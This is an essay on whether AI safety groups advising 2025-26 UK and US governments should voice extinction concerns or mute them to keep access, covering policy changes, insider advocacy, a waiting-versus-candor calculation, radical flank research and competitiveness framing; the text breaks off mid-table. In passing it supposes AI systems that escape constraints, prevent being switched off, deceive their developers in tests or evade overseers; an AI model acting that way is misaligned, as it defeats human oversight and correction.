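# Access or candor: how AI safety groups advise governments that put AI opportunity first

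## What changed in 2025 and the choice it created

AI safety groups try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through research, policy advice, public campaigning or training. Many people in these groups take extinction risk seriously, meaning the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. The groups do not build the most powerful systems and cannot make law, so much of what they hope to achieve depends on persuading governments. Since early 2025, the UK and US governments have been opportunity-first, meaning that their AI policy ranks growth, adoption and national competitiveness above precaution. The groups have had to decide how much of what they believe to tell these governments.

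The worry about extinction centers on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their goals, and they have no reliable way to confirm that a system will pursue what they intended. The damage stays limited as long as people can notice a fault and switch the system off, but a system much more capable than people might anticipate that response and prevent it. Sanger and Volz, two journalists who surveyed the debate in September 2026, describe the developments that researchers fear would lead there: AI that improves itself automatically, and AI agents that escape their constraints and carry out tasks in ways that conflict with human intentions. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on keeping AI systems to human goals at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 percent.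 Nobody can check such a number, and many computer scientists think the warnings are exaggerated. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. David Sacks, his former AI czar, called one prominent warning a media operation to scare the public, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fear. Sacks and Huang were addressing the motives behind the warnings, not whether the warnings are correct.

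### The policy turn

Britain moved first, publishing the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, led the work on its 50 recommendations, which the UK government presented as a roadmap to growth and productivity. Clifford wanted ministers to ask whether each element of the plan helped people trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK. He also judged underinvesting and underpreparing to be much riskier than the opposite, which is a clear statement of opportunity-first policy. In the government's response, published the same day, the Prime Minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation".

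In Recommendation 23, though, Clifford urged the government to keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models. He also thought it essential that the government decide quickly how to regulate those models. A safety group reading the plan in January 2025 could conclude that safety had become a lower priority but that the government still wanted advice on it.

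The change was blunter in Washington. In October 2023 President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Biden's AI order was 59th of the 78 items on the new order's list of revocations. In the preamble Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but did not mention AI.

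Trump gave his reasons three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. He also wrote of revoking AI policies in this order, but his letter to the Speaker in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that the order of 20 January had already done so. The new order also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the July 2025 plan included some safety measures.

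On 11 February Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to world leaders in Paris. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of the conference a couple of years before. He promised to keep American AI the world's standard, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said he wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and good for workers. He also argued against precaution on the grounds that restricting development now would unfairly benefit incumbent firms. The Washington Times (2025) highlighted the sentence that left the least room for safety groups, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

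Three days after that, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the new name was meant to convey. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) gave the same explanation to the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute*. The list includes only things that people do with AI and omits the possibility that an AI system might itself act against people.

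Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and he had a point. In a ministerial statement of 24 February (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the House of Lords version, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers now justified the work by starting with the prosperity that the Opportunities Plan would bring and adding that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks. The emphasis on security did not reassure the AI Now Institute, a research group, which objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that frontier models in military and national security settings carry significant risks of their own.

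The American institute kept its name until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). (In 2026 it became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" added to the name.) The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government. It also asked CAISI to reach voluntary testing agreements with developers and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

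Observers disagreed about how much this changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treated the new center as a continuation of the old institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation to speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group's reading holds up reasonably well for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because CAISI was to keep testing for both. Carvao's seems closer for extinction, since the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and a danger from systems that nobody has yet built is hard to demonstrate.

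### Who faced the choice

The groups want different things from officials. A think tank needs them to ask it questions and read the answers. The *Annual Report 2025* of GovAI, which studies AI governance, describes a growing number of requests for expert input. A technical institute needs a public body that understands its findings and has the authority to act on them. Apollo Research's *Global Policy*, for instance, offers governments help with designing technical rules for frontier AI, and in November 2025 the institute published a playbook on loss of control. Fellowship programs, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service in Washington, prepare specialists for government work and place them in it, so they need offices willing to take their fellows. Campaigners such as ControlAI, which briefs British members of parliament about extinction risk, need politicians who will speak and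 vote. They can keep going after many refusals because there are hundreds of members to approach.

Most of these groups, then, want access, which means being consulted, answered and trusted by officials who can change a decision. In his 2026 essay *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel, the co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, roughly divides such groups into insiders and outsiders. Insiders advise officials privately or work inside institutions, while outsiders use public pressure. He names ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as outsiders, and thinks that such groups are freer to say what they believe about extinction. Insiders, he says, are generally cautious with their language and content with small improvements. He also calls this a caricature because some insiders do talk about extinction, although being an insider and keeping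 quiet often go together.

A group faces a dilemma if it believes that AI could cause human extinction and that government action could make this less likely, but suspects that officials in an opportunity-first government will stop consulting people who say so. It can choose candor, which means stating how severe it believes the risk to be and what it thinks the risk requires, but it may then lose its access. Or it can choose muting, which means leaving its belief about extinction unsaid while saying nothing false. This keeps its access, but the officials may never hear the concern that led the group to advise them.

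This is a dilemma only if candor reduces safety groups' access and access changes government decisions. Both are empirical claims, and either could be false. If officials do not mind plain speech, the groups have no reason to soften their advice. If officials listen politely and then do what they had already planned, the groups gain little by softening it to keep access.

A group also doesn't have to make this choice once and for all. Charbel advises patience in the ministry, but he has written publicly, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, that catastrophe is plausibly only a few years off. He also thinks an adviser must at some point tell officials what he really believes or risk becoming a sycophant. So part of the disagreement is about when to be candid. The harm from waiting depends on how much officials already know, and by Charbel's account they know very little.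 He reports in the same essay that his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below the bottom level of the scale he uses.

### Four acts that people run together

People who argue about muting tend to lump together four things an adviser might do: state a falsehood, mute a belief, choose which true reason to stress, and ask for less than she thinks necessary. These acts differ a good deal in what they conceal.

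In the United States, a law mandating tests of frontier models would replace the voluntary agreements of 2025 with a requirement that developers submit their most capable models to the government before release. An adviser who supports such a law might believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, that testing would catch some dangerous systems in time, and that ultimately only a halt to building superintelligence would be enough.

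If she tells the minister that every model that passes the tests is safe, she is lying, because she does not believe it.

If her briefing covers bioweapons and cyberattacks, both of which worry her, but leaves out extinction, she has muted her view even though every sentence is true. She may not be able to keep this up, because the minister may ask whether she thinks AI could kill us all. She would then have to answer, decline to answer or lie.

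An adviser can choose which true reason to stress without hiding anything. She might open by saying that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and set out the extinction risk on page four. Clifford wrote in the Opportunities Plan that regulation, safety and assurance can drive innovation and growth, so the government has already accepted this argument. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends looking for overlaps like this. One of its examples is better government monitoring of AI capabilities, which would also help an innovation-minded government spot technology trends. When the adviser justifies a safety measure by its benefit to national security, industry or the race with China, she is using competitiveness framing. This is honest as long as she believes the benefit is real. If she privately expects testing to slow British firms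 down but claims the opposite, she is back to falsehood, and if she also leaves out the extinction risk, she is muting as well.

Finally, she can tell the minister everything, including her view that only a halt would suffice, and still ask only for testing. She may have good reason to, since testing fits more easily than a halt within the Overton window, the range of positions that politicians can take without seeming extreme. Her small request becomes muting only if she lets the minister conclude that testing would be enough. Charbel thinks outsiders sometimes neglect similarly modest measures that have a real chance of passing, such as transparency rules or mandatory incident reporting, while they press for a moratorium. A group could pursue such measures, as he advises, without muting anything.

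The case for muting is that a few officials may decide what a government does about AI, and an adviser who alarms them at the first meeting may never get a second, where she could have won something. Critics make three objections. First, muting damages a group's credibility, because officials who find out what it believed all along will wonder what else it left out. Second, it lends legitimacy to acceleration, because ministers who are speeding up AI development can point to the safety experts they consulted; a commenter on Charbel's essay wanted an adviser's standing to rest on being right and "not on offering political cover". Third, it leads officials to disbelieve later warnings, because after years of hearing about fraud and cyberattacks, they have little reason to trust the same adviser when she starts to talk about extinction.

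## How access is earned and what it buys

The defense of muting rests on the claim that a handful of officials make government decisions and listen to people they already trust. Charbel describes in detail how an adviser earns that trust. He came from technical safety research, began in governance as an outsider, and at first found private policy work "alien and slightly distasteful". He estimates that about 70 percent of CeSIA's work is now invisible to the public, mostly private memos and letters written for a single policymaker.

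### Three kinds of meeting

Charbel sorts meetings with officials into three kinds. In the first, which he calls the bazooka, the adviser delivers a prepared briefing on the dangers without spending much time on what the official needs. This is reasonable if she expects to get only one meeting. But if the official doesn't follow the argument the first time, she may have damaged the relationship she would need to explain it again. Charbel associates the style with technically trained newcomers who expect dangerous AI soon and feel they have no time for anything slower.

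In the second kind of meeting she is a useful assistant. She listens, finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with her own worries. She might send a short note on a question that puzzles him, or introduce him to someone he should know. Charbel thinks her memos should reflect her understanding of the risks. Often, though, she uses them mainly to assure the official that he can safely back a measure because another official document already uses the same language. She can also suggest things nobody in the ministry has considered, as long as they are within the Overton window.

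Weeks or months later, the official has a question close to what she cares about, and he calls her. By then she is a trusted adviser and the two can speak much more freely. Charbel thinks this is when she can get her real message across. In his experience, being blunt from the start damages relationships, while small services gradually strengthen them. This is one practitioner's experience, mostly in Paris and in international bodies, and he doesn't compare it with that of advisers who were blunt from the start and kept their access.

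Charbel accepts that an insider must eventually say what she believes, so he is defending delay rather than silence. A delay of a few months probably does little harm, but Charbel doesn't specify when it should end. The adviser will always have another memo to write first, and the more useful she has made herself, the more she stands to lose by saying something alarming.

### Hundreds of legislators, three or four officials

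Charbel thinks whether bluntness is a mistake depends on how many chances the adviser has. A campaigner who puts off one of several hundred legislators can see another the next day. In the executive branch, potentially only three or four people matter on AI, and they all talk to one another. A bad first impression on one of them loses her a quarter of her audience, and perhaps the rest once that official mentions it to his colleagues.

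This argument is strongest in France, the system Charbel knows best. The EU's AI Act already settles much of what a French legislator might want to decide about AI. Most of the remaining decisions belong to the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries. The president's office sets the country's broad direction, and the others decide matters such as what the French AI safety institute works on. Charbel would rather talk to the two or three people who matter there than try to persuade the whole parliament. If CeSIA had three times the staff, though, he would assign a third of them to work with legislators, because sympathetic members can sign open letters, ask questions in committee and give officials political cover.

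He accepts that Britain is different. Ministers there come from Parliament, and pressure from ordinary members can force the government to act, so he thinks it makes sense for ControlAI to have briefed more than 140 British lawmakers. He says he has no experience of the United States, but notes that Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier AI developers, was particularly effective. This suggests that a single well-chosen legislator can sometimes matter as much as a well-placed official.

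Officials also have powers that legislatures lack, such as enforcing laws and running most of the international forums where governments discuss AI. The AI Act does not cover military systems or models that a company uses internally without releasing them, so any European response to those has to come from executive decisions.

This kind of access is fragile because it depends on who holds office. Charbel says it will most likely disappear on election day, and he admits that relying on it creates a "dangerous single point of failure". Influence through legislatures and public opinion builds more slowly but survives a hostile administration better. He also admits that if Washington refuses to engage on AI governance through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. In response, he says anyone who can do insider work at the White House should prioritize it.

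### What access has bought

The most concrete wins Charbel claims are changes to official texts. One is in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a questionnaire for AI companies that the G7 initiated and the OECD administers, with public answers. CeSIA made sure it included a question on whistleblower protection and another on the thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become unreasonable unless the company reduced it. The second is in a UNESCO working group's draft report on red lines, meaning things that AI should never do or that people should never do with it. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, and it had almost nothing on loss of control. CeSIA objected and drafted a section on behaviors, which went into the text.

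These wins are modest, since a company can answer a question evasively and a UNESCO report binds nobody. But a public answer about thresholds at least gives critics something to hold the company to later. The UNESCO case supports having access to drafters more than it supports muting, because CeSIA succeeded by telling the drafters privately that they had left out loss of control.

Charbel also lists much larger achievements and asks his readers who was behind them. He cites the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the commitments negotiated in Seoul that led most companies to publish safety frameworks, and the inclusion of civil society, alongside industry, in drafting the EU's code of practice for such models. He is sure that none of this happened by luck, but he later added a note saying that CeSIA was not part of the vast majority of the discussions behind these achievements.

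A commenter who works closely with the French AI safety groups doubted even the smaller share of credit. He wrote that attribution is very hard to measure and that the outcomes seemed to him unlikely to have come from CeSIA's actions. Charbel replied that the only results he attributes concretely to CeSIA are ones that outsiders can check, or soon will be able to. He named four: the Hiroshima changes, the UNESCO section, an interview that CeSIA arranged between Yoshua Bengio and France's most-followed news YouTuber, and an opinion poll. This is a fair answer, but checking that CeSIA wrote a sentence doesn't show whether officials would have written something similar without it. The interview and the poll are also public work. The interview took CeSIA less than a day and had over 600,000 views on YouTube alone.

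One of Charbel's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations in ways that will change policy. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language that was already inside the Overton window, so a high count may show that the government has shaped the group, rather than the reverse. Charbel says he takes this objection seriously, and he should, because an adviser who cuts the most alarming paragraph from her memo can expect more citations even if officials understand the danger no better.

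The same commenter also worried more generally that private work lacks a way to correct mistakes. If a group publishes a bad report, critics will say so and its reputation will suffer, but a minister's aide who gets bad advice in private may simply stop answering, and nobody learns why. Since only a few officials matter, a clumsy adviser can end access for every other safety group without any of them finding out. Charbel's reason for being careful with those officials is therefore also a reason to want more scrutiny of the people who talk to them, but the privacy that makes the method work prevents that scrutiny.

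The commenter also thought that the role pushes advisers toward flattery. A trusted adviser has good reason not to be the one who raises something disturbing, and may end up slowing things down where she meant to speed them up. He wanted insiders to state openly what they think and why, not to do less insider work. Charbel and his critic therefore agree that the adviser must eventually speak up, but they disagree about whether someone who has spent months being agreeable will still be in a position to do so.

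How much the small wins are worth depends partly on a technical disagreement. Charbel suspects that insiders trust defense in depth more than outsiders do. This approach stacks many imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each miss a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in 0.8 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same cause defeats all three, they miss it about 20 percent of the time, and the second and third safeguards add almost nothing. Charbel concedes that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could beat every layer through the same ability, such as long-term planning. He thinks governance measures are less exposed to this, because audits, deployment limits and liability rules fail for different reasons. He hopes that some layer will catch an AI misbehaving and that this will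 make politicians take the danger seriously. People who share that hope will see a new question in the Hiroshima questionnaire as a small but real gain, while people who expect the layers to fail together will see very little value in it.

### When waiting pays

A simple calculation helps to show what the case for patience depends on. The numbers below are invented and only their relations matter.

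Suppose that there will be some decisive moment, perhaps a crisis or a treaty negotiation, when being heard by the right official is worth V. Being heard now is worth N. A group that is candid today collects N, and has a chance s of still having access when the decisive moment comes. It can therefore expect N + sV. A group that mutes its view today collects nothing for the warning it didn't give, but has a higher chance w of still having access. When it finally speaks, its warning keeps only a fraction b of the weight it would otherwise have had, because officials may wonder why they are hearing it so late. The muted group can expect wbV. Waiting is therefore the better choice if

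V(wb − s) > N.

Suppose V = 100, N = 10, w = 0.5 and s = 0.2. If the late warning keeps 70 percent of its weight (b = 0.7), the left side is 100 × (0.35 − 0.2) = 15, which is more than N, so waiting is better. If it keeps only half, the left side falls to 5 and waiting is worse. The break-even point is b = 0.6. Muting can therefore be the wrong choice even when it more than doubles a group's chance of access.

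| What changes | w | s | b | V(wb − s) | Against N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 15 | Waiting wins |
| The late warning loses more weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | Waiting loses |
| Some of the muted group's contacts leave | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8 | Waiting loses |
| An election halves everyone's access | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.5 | Waiting loses |
| Candid groups become more welcome | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5 | Waiting loses |

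Elections and staff turnover mainly affect w. The trust that Charbel describes is personal, so when the official changes jobs, the adviser may have to start again with the official's successor. In the table's election row, an election that halves both groups' access raises the break-even value of b from 0.6 to 0.8, because the candid group has already been heard while the muted group has not yet gained anything by waiting.

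The other chance, s, rises when extinction becomes a normal topic in government and falls when officials come to associate people who discuss it with extremism. The weight b probably depends on how long the group waited and what it let officials assume in the meantime. An adviser who held back for two months can explain herself much more easily than one who held back for five years while the official repeated her reassuring memos in speeches.

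N is difficult to judge. Officials who have never heard the argument have the most to learn from it, which suggests that N is large. But Charbel has also written that a single meeting changes almost nothing and that officials need to hear a message repeatedly, from several independent people. That makes one blunt meeting worth less, but it also means that a group that waits gives up all the repetitions, not just the first. V is large only if officials still have a real choice to make when the moment comes. If AI development is beyond their control by then, neither group gains much from access.

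The formula understates the case for insiders a bit, because it ignores what a muted group wins in the meantime. When b is 0.5, waiting loses by 5, so smaller wins would reverse the result if together they were worth more than 5, or a twentieth of the value of being heard at the decisive moment. Two questions in a questionnaire for companies probably aren't worth that much, but several years of such changes in many official texts might be.

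It also leaves out the middle course that Charbel recommends, which is to earn trust for a few months and then speak. If that works, w stays high, b stays close to 1, and this course beats both other options. Whether it works depends on the adviser recognizing when to speak and then doing so.

### Whether outsiders help insiders

The calculation treats each group as if it acted alone, but one group's candor might change another's access. A colleague of Charbel's suggested that outsiders may deserve some of the credit he gives to insiders, since outside pressure may have created the conditions that let insiders push at all. Charbel partly agrees. He says serious coverage of AI risk in the English-language press made it easier to gain access in many places, although someone still had to use it.

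An early draft of his essay said that the general public has no power. He has since withdrawn this claim because public concerns affect what officials can spend time on. Child safety, for instance, dominates AI policy in several countries because voters worry about it, not because experts ranked it first. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which the French supported AI red lines by nine to one. Charbel uses it to tell political advisers that they can back red lines without political risk, which is the same reassurance that a useful assistant offers in her memos.

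That is help from a public that already supports a moderate measure. Separately, the presence of a more radical group could raise or lower support for the moderates in the same movement, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. People might find the moderates reasonable by comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect, or they might let their dislike of the radicals spread to everyone who shares the cause.

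Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this on the climate movement with 1,656 people from an online panel. Each participant first read one of four versions of a description of a group called Climate Action Today, which varied the group's aims and tactics separately. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years (the moderate aim) or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year (the radical aim). Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Every participant then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully. They rated this second group on 100-point scales.

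Support for this second group averaged 73.15 among participants who had read about stone-throwing and 69.31 among those who had read about marches. Willingness to act on its behalf was 53.13 and 48.88, respectively. Participants also saw its tactics as less radical when they had just read about violent ones, as the contrast explanation predicts. The gain in support is statistically reliable but small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group lost support. An earlier experiment on animal rights by the same researchers gave a similar result.

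Radical aims, however, had no significant effect on how participants saw the moderate group. The effect came from violence and property damage, which PauseAI and its peers reject. Outsiders in AI safety differ from insiders mainly in what they ask for. PauseAI wants a pause and an insider may want mandatory testing, but both use lawful means. On this evidence, a group that peacefully demands a halt does little to make a request for testing look reasonable.

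The experiment also differs from the setting of a ministry. It measured the opinions of members of the public a few minutes after they had read about both groups, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading the descriptions so close together probably favored contrast over guilt by association. It did not test what three or four officials would think, or whether years of demands for a halt might widen the Overton window. Outsiders may well help insiders in that slower way, but the radical flank research gives insiders little reason to count on it.

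### When the division of roles fails

Even so, a movement could try to divide the work, with outsiders saying the alarming things and insiders negotiating details. This works only if officials and the public see two distinct groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents can persuade people that the two wings are really one, moderates may benefit less or, in the extreme case, end up worse off.

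Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted that this would happen to AI safety. Writing shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argued that few people outside the field know the expert case for AI safety, so most would judge it by the most visible protests. The two wings would probably also share funders, and he reported that senior administration officials were already tracing safety money and dismissing advice they could link to it. He also worried that a movement could weaken existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition looked like genuine popular feeling. If safety groups had visibly organized it, supporters of the moratorium could have called it manufactured. He prefers small organizations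 with a constituency of their own, such as the youth group Encode.

Events in April 2026 partly confirmed his fear. A man allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and federal officials said he was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction". He had posted in PauseAI's online forum, which anyone can join. Duffy (2026), in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, reports that PauseAI disavowed the attack and said he was not a formal member. OpenAI had earlier locked down its offices over an alleged threat from an activist, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes, and PauseAI condemned violence then too. The White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan still wrote that "the doomers" needed to look at what they had helped incite, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing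 has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). That term covers both researchers who publish technical papers and people who march, and Krishnan worked in an office that any American insider would want to reach.

One hostile essay shows why disavowing violence may not be enough. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* puts Yudkowsky, PauseAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute in a single movement. It grants that the groups' condemnations of violence seem sincere, but argues that anyone who truly expects extinction has no good reason to stop at writing articles. The argument is poor because it doesn't address whether violence would make extinction any less likely. It is still politically awkward because it targets a belief that many insiders share. An insider who holds that belief can point out that her methods differ from those of a man with a firebomb,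 but she can't honestly call his fear ridiculous. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preventing radicalization has to be a continuing effort.

By September 2026, critics were attacking even technical groups. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from the social network X after a wave of public alarm about AI. The posts linked calls for regulation to extremism and partisan politics. One of the nine lines of attack he identified targeted METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, work far removed from street protest. Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting this message, so his sample is weak evidence of how many people believe it. But he counts the White House among the accounts that took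 part, so at least some of the officials insiders want to persuade were not distinguishing technical groups from protesters.

Groups can also divide the roles while working together. Charbel recommends that well-connected groups bring officials together and let others do the blunt talking, since the most candid people often lack the time or standing to organize such a meeting. His example is AI Safety Connect, which runs large side events at international AI summits. Policymakers there have listened to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers doom all but certain, and Charbel says some of them were shaken afterwards. This way the officials hear the warning and the host keeps her standing, though she could still lose it if one of them asks whether she agrees with the speaker.

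## Presenting safety measures as competitiveness measures

An adviser who writes to a government under her own name has to justify each measure herself. Many safety measures both make a disaster less likely and help the country or its companies get ahead. With competitiveness framing, she presents the competitive benefit first.

In early 2025 the White House in effect encouraged groups to present safety measures this way. It invited the public to suggest what should go into the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in pursuit of AI dominance. NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, added that the plan should keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering companies. NITRD published 10,068 responses, and several safety groups also put theirs online, so anyone can compare what the groups wanted with the reasons they gave.

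### Two reasons for the same measure

Five measures came up repeatedly: protecting model weights, export controls, interpretability research, government testing, and incident reporting. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without going through its owner. Export controls limit which countries can buy the specialized chips that advanced models need. Interpretability research aims to explain how a model arrives at its outputs.

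| Measure | Safety reason | Competitiveness reason | What the competitiveness reason leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Thieves could remove safeguards, and more groups would hold dangerous models | Rivals could steal models that cost American firms billions | Danger from what the owner does with the model |
| Chip export controls | Fewer developers can build dangerous systems | China stays behind | Danger from American developers |
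| Government testing | Officials can find dangerous abilities and stop a release | Customers trust tested products, and officials learn how far China has got | What to do when an American model fails |
| Incident reporting | Near misses show that developers are losing control of their systems | Agencies hear quickly about thefts and cyberattacks | Misbehavior inside a company that no attacker caused |
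| Interpretability research | Researchers might catch a model that hides its aims | Armed forces and firms can rely on models they understand | Any need to wait until the research succeeds |

The two reasons often support different versions of the same measure.

The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that wants to speed up scientific and industrial progress, asked the government to keep models with strong offensive abilities in cybersecurity and biotechnology away from adversaries. For other models, it wanted American open source versions, whose weights anyone can download, to become the world's first choice. In its finished plan, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House backed open-weight models partly because they could become global standards. American leadership can therefore be a reason either to restrict weights or to release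 them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), Jason Van Beek took the stricter view, calling open release of the most powerful models a free giveaway to adversaries and opposing any open source exception to export controls on them.

The two groups also disagreed about chips. Van Beek wanted the chips behind the most dangerous models to shut down unless an authorized server regularly renewed their license. The Institute for Progress proposed looser export limits for chips with features such as location tracking, but it ruled out insecure "kill switches" because they would erode trust in American technology. Van Beek justified his switch by pointing to foreign adversaries. Someone trying to shut down an American system that had escaped control would also want such a switch, but a company selling chips abroad would much prefer the Institute's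 design.

Testing can drift further from its safety purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* suggests that the AI Safety Institute might focus on enforcing export controls. In the July plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Neither task would help show whether an American model resists being switched off.

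Even a group that worries about loss of control can leave it out of a proposal written in the language of security. Van Beek proposed that companies report critical incidents within 72 hours, and his list covers unauthorized access, exploitable vulnerabilities, AI-assisted cyber threats and incidents in critical infrastructure. A model that deceives its own developers during internal tests doesn't clearly fit any of these. He covered that case separately, with a whistleblower program for signs that a company is losing control of its AI.

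### When the measure becomes costly

A useful test of competitiveness framing is whether an official who believed only the competitiveness reason would keep the measure if it became more burdensome. Suppose a measure is worth 3 to him for competitiveness and another 10 for safety, and its burden is 2. He keeps it even if he has heard only the competitiveness reason. If the burden rises to 5, he keeps it only if he has also heard the safety reason. The framing therefore does no harm while the burden is below 3, but it fails when the burden is between 3 and 13.

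Many safety measures reduce competitiveness. A three-month delay for testing matters little when American firms are far ahead, but a great deal when a Chinese rival is about to release something similar. If more powerful systems are also more dangerous, safety measures will reduce competitiveness most at about the time when officials have the strongest safety reason to adopt them.

Protecting weights does well on this test, because the more valuable a model becomes, the more its owner's government wants to guard it. But the Institute for Progress argues that American developers are racing each other, so a firm that paid for enough security to stop China's best state hackers would risk falling behind. It proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with power plants to companies that accept strict security requirements. An official who cares only about competition with China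 has good reason to offer that deal.

Export controls are harder to present as a competitiveness measure. The Institute for Progress supports them and wanted to extend them to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. But it concedes that blanket bans weaken American firms in the restricted markets and may eventually push supply chains away from American technology. An official concerned mainly with chip sales could use that concession to argue for selling the chips.

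Testing loses support when it would delay an important American release, and incident reporting may lose support when the reports start to embarrass American companies. Interpretability research keeps its support because it is cheap and nobody has much reason to oppose it, but funding it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model that nobody understands.

The test is a little too strict for measures that produce information. An official might set up a testing center to help exporters and later read its report on a model that tried to evade its overseers. He would then have a safety reason to support the center that no adviser gave him. Incident reporting and interpretability research could work the same way, though export controls mostly could not. This is a good argument for starting such measures on whatever grounds an official will accept. But it depends on someone at the center looking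 for safety problems, and an official who has heard only about exports has no reason to ask for that.

### A halt and an agreement with China

Some safety measures have almost no justification on competitiveness grounds. If the United States unilaterally stopped developing frontier AI, it would give up its lead. In April 2025, the Future of Life Institute's policy director complained that AI companies in Washington were presenting regulation as surrender to China, according to the summary of his talk in *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025). That argument is exaggerated when applied to incident reporting, but it is a serious objection to a unilateral halt.

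An agreement with China looks more promising, since a treaty that stopped both countries while America was ahead would preserve America's lead. But China might refuse to sign for the same reason, and an official who thinks America will win the race has little reason to settle for a treaty. He would want one if he believed that neither country could control the system it was racing to build, but muting leaves that belief out.

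The Action Fund recommends that the United States gather intelligence on foreign AI projects and develop offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from the most dangerous ones. This deterrence would substitute for an agreement with those rivals. It fits the administration's outlook well because it restrains other countries. It wouldn't stop an American company from pursuing an equally dangerous project, although the Action Fund also asks for stronger reporting by developers.

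This matters most to groups that think lesser measures are not enough. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judge that the current course has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. They favor an international "off switch", meaning that governments would build the means to restrict dangerous AI development and then use them to halt it. A group with these views could present nearly all its proposals as competitiveness measures, but not the halt, which it considers decisive.

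### What the groups told the White House

MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* summarizes a submission that openly presented AI as an existential risk but stressed that its recommendations would help "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". The table compares it with four other submissions and with ControlAI's, the bluntest of them.

| Group | Extinction or loss of control | Reasons it stresses | Binding rules it wants |
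|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Names extinction | Large-scale risks, government capacity, US leadership | Restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI |
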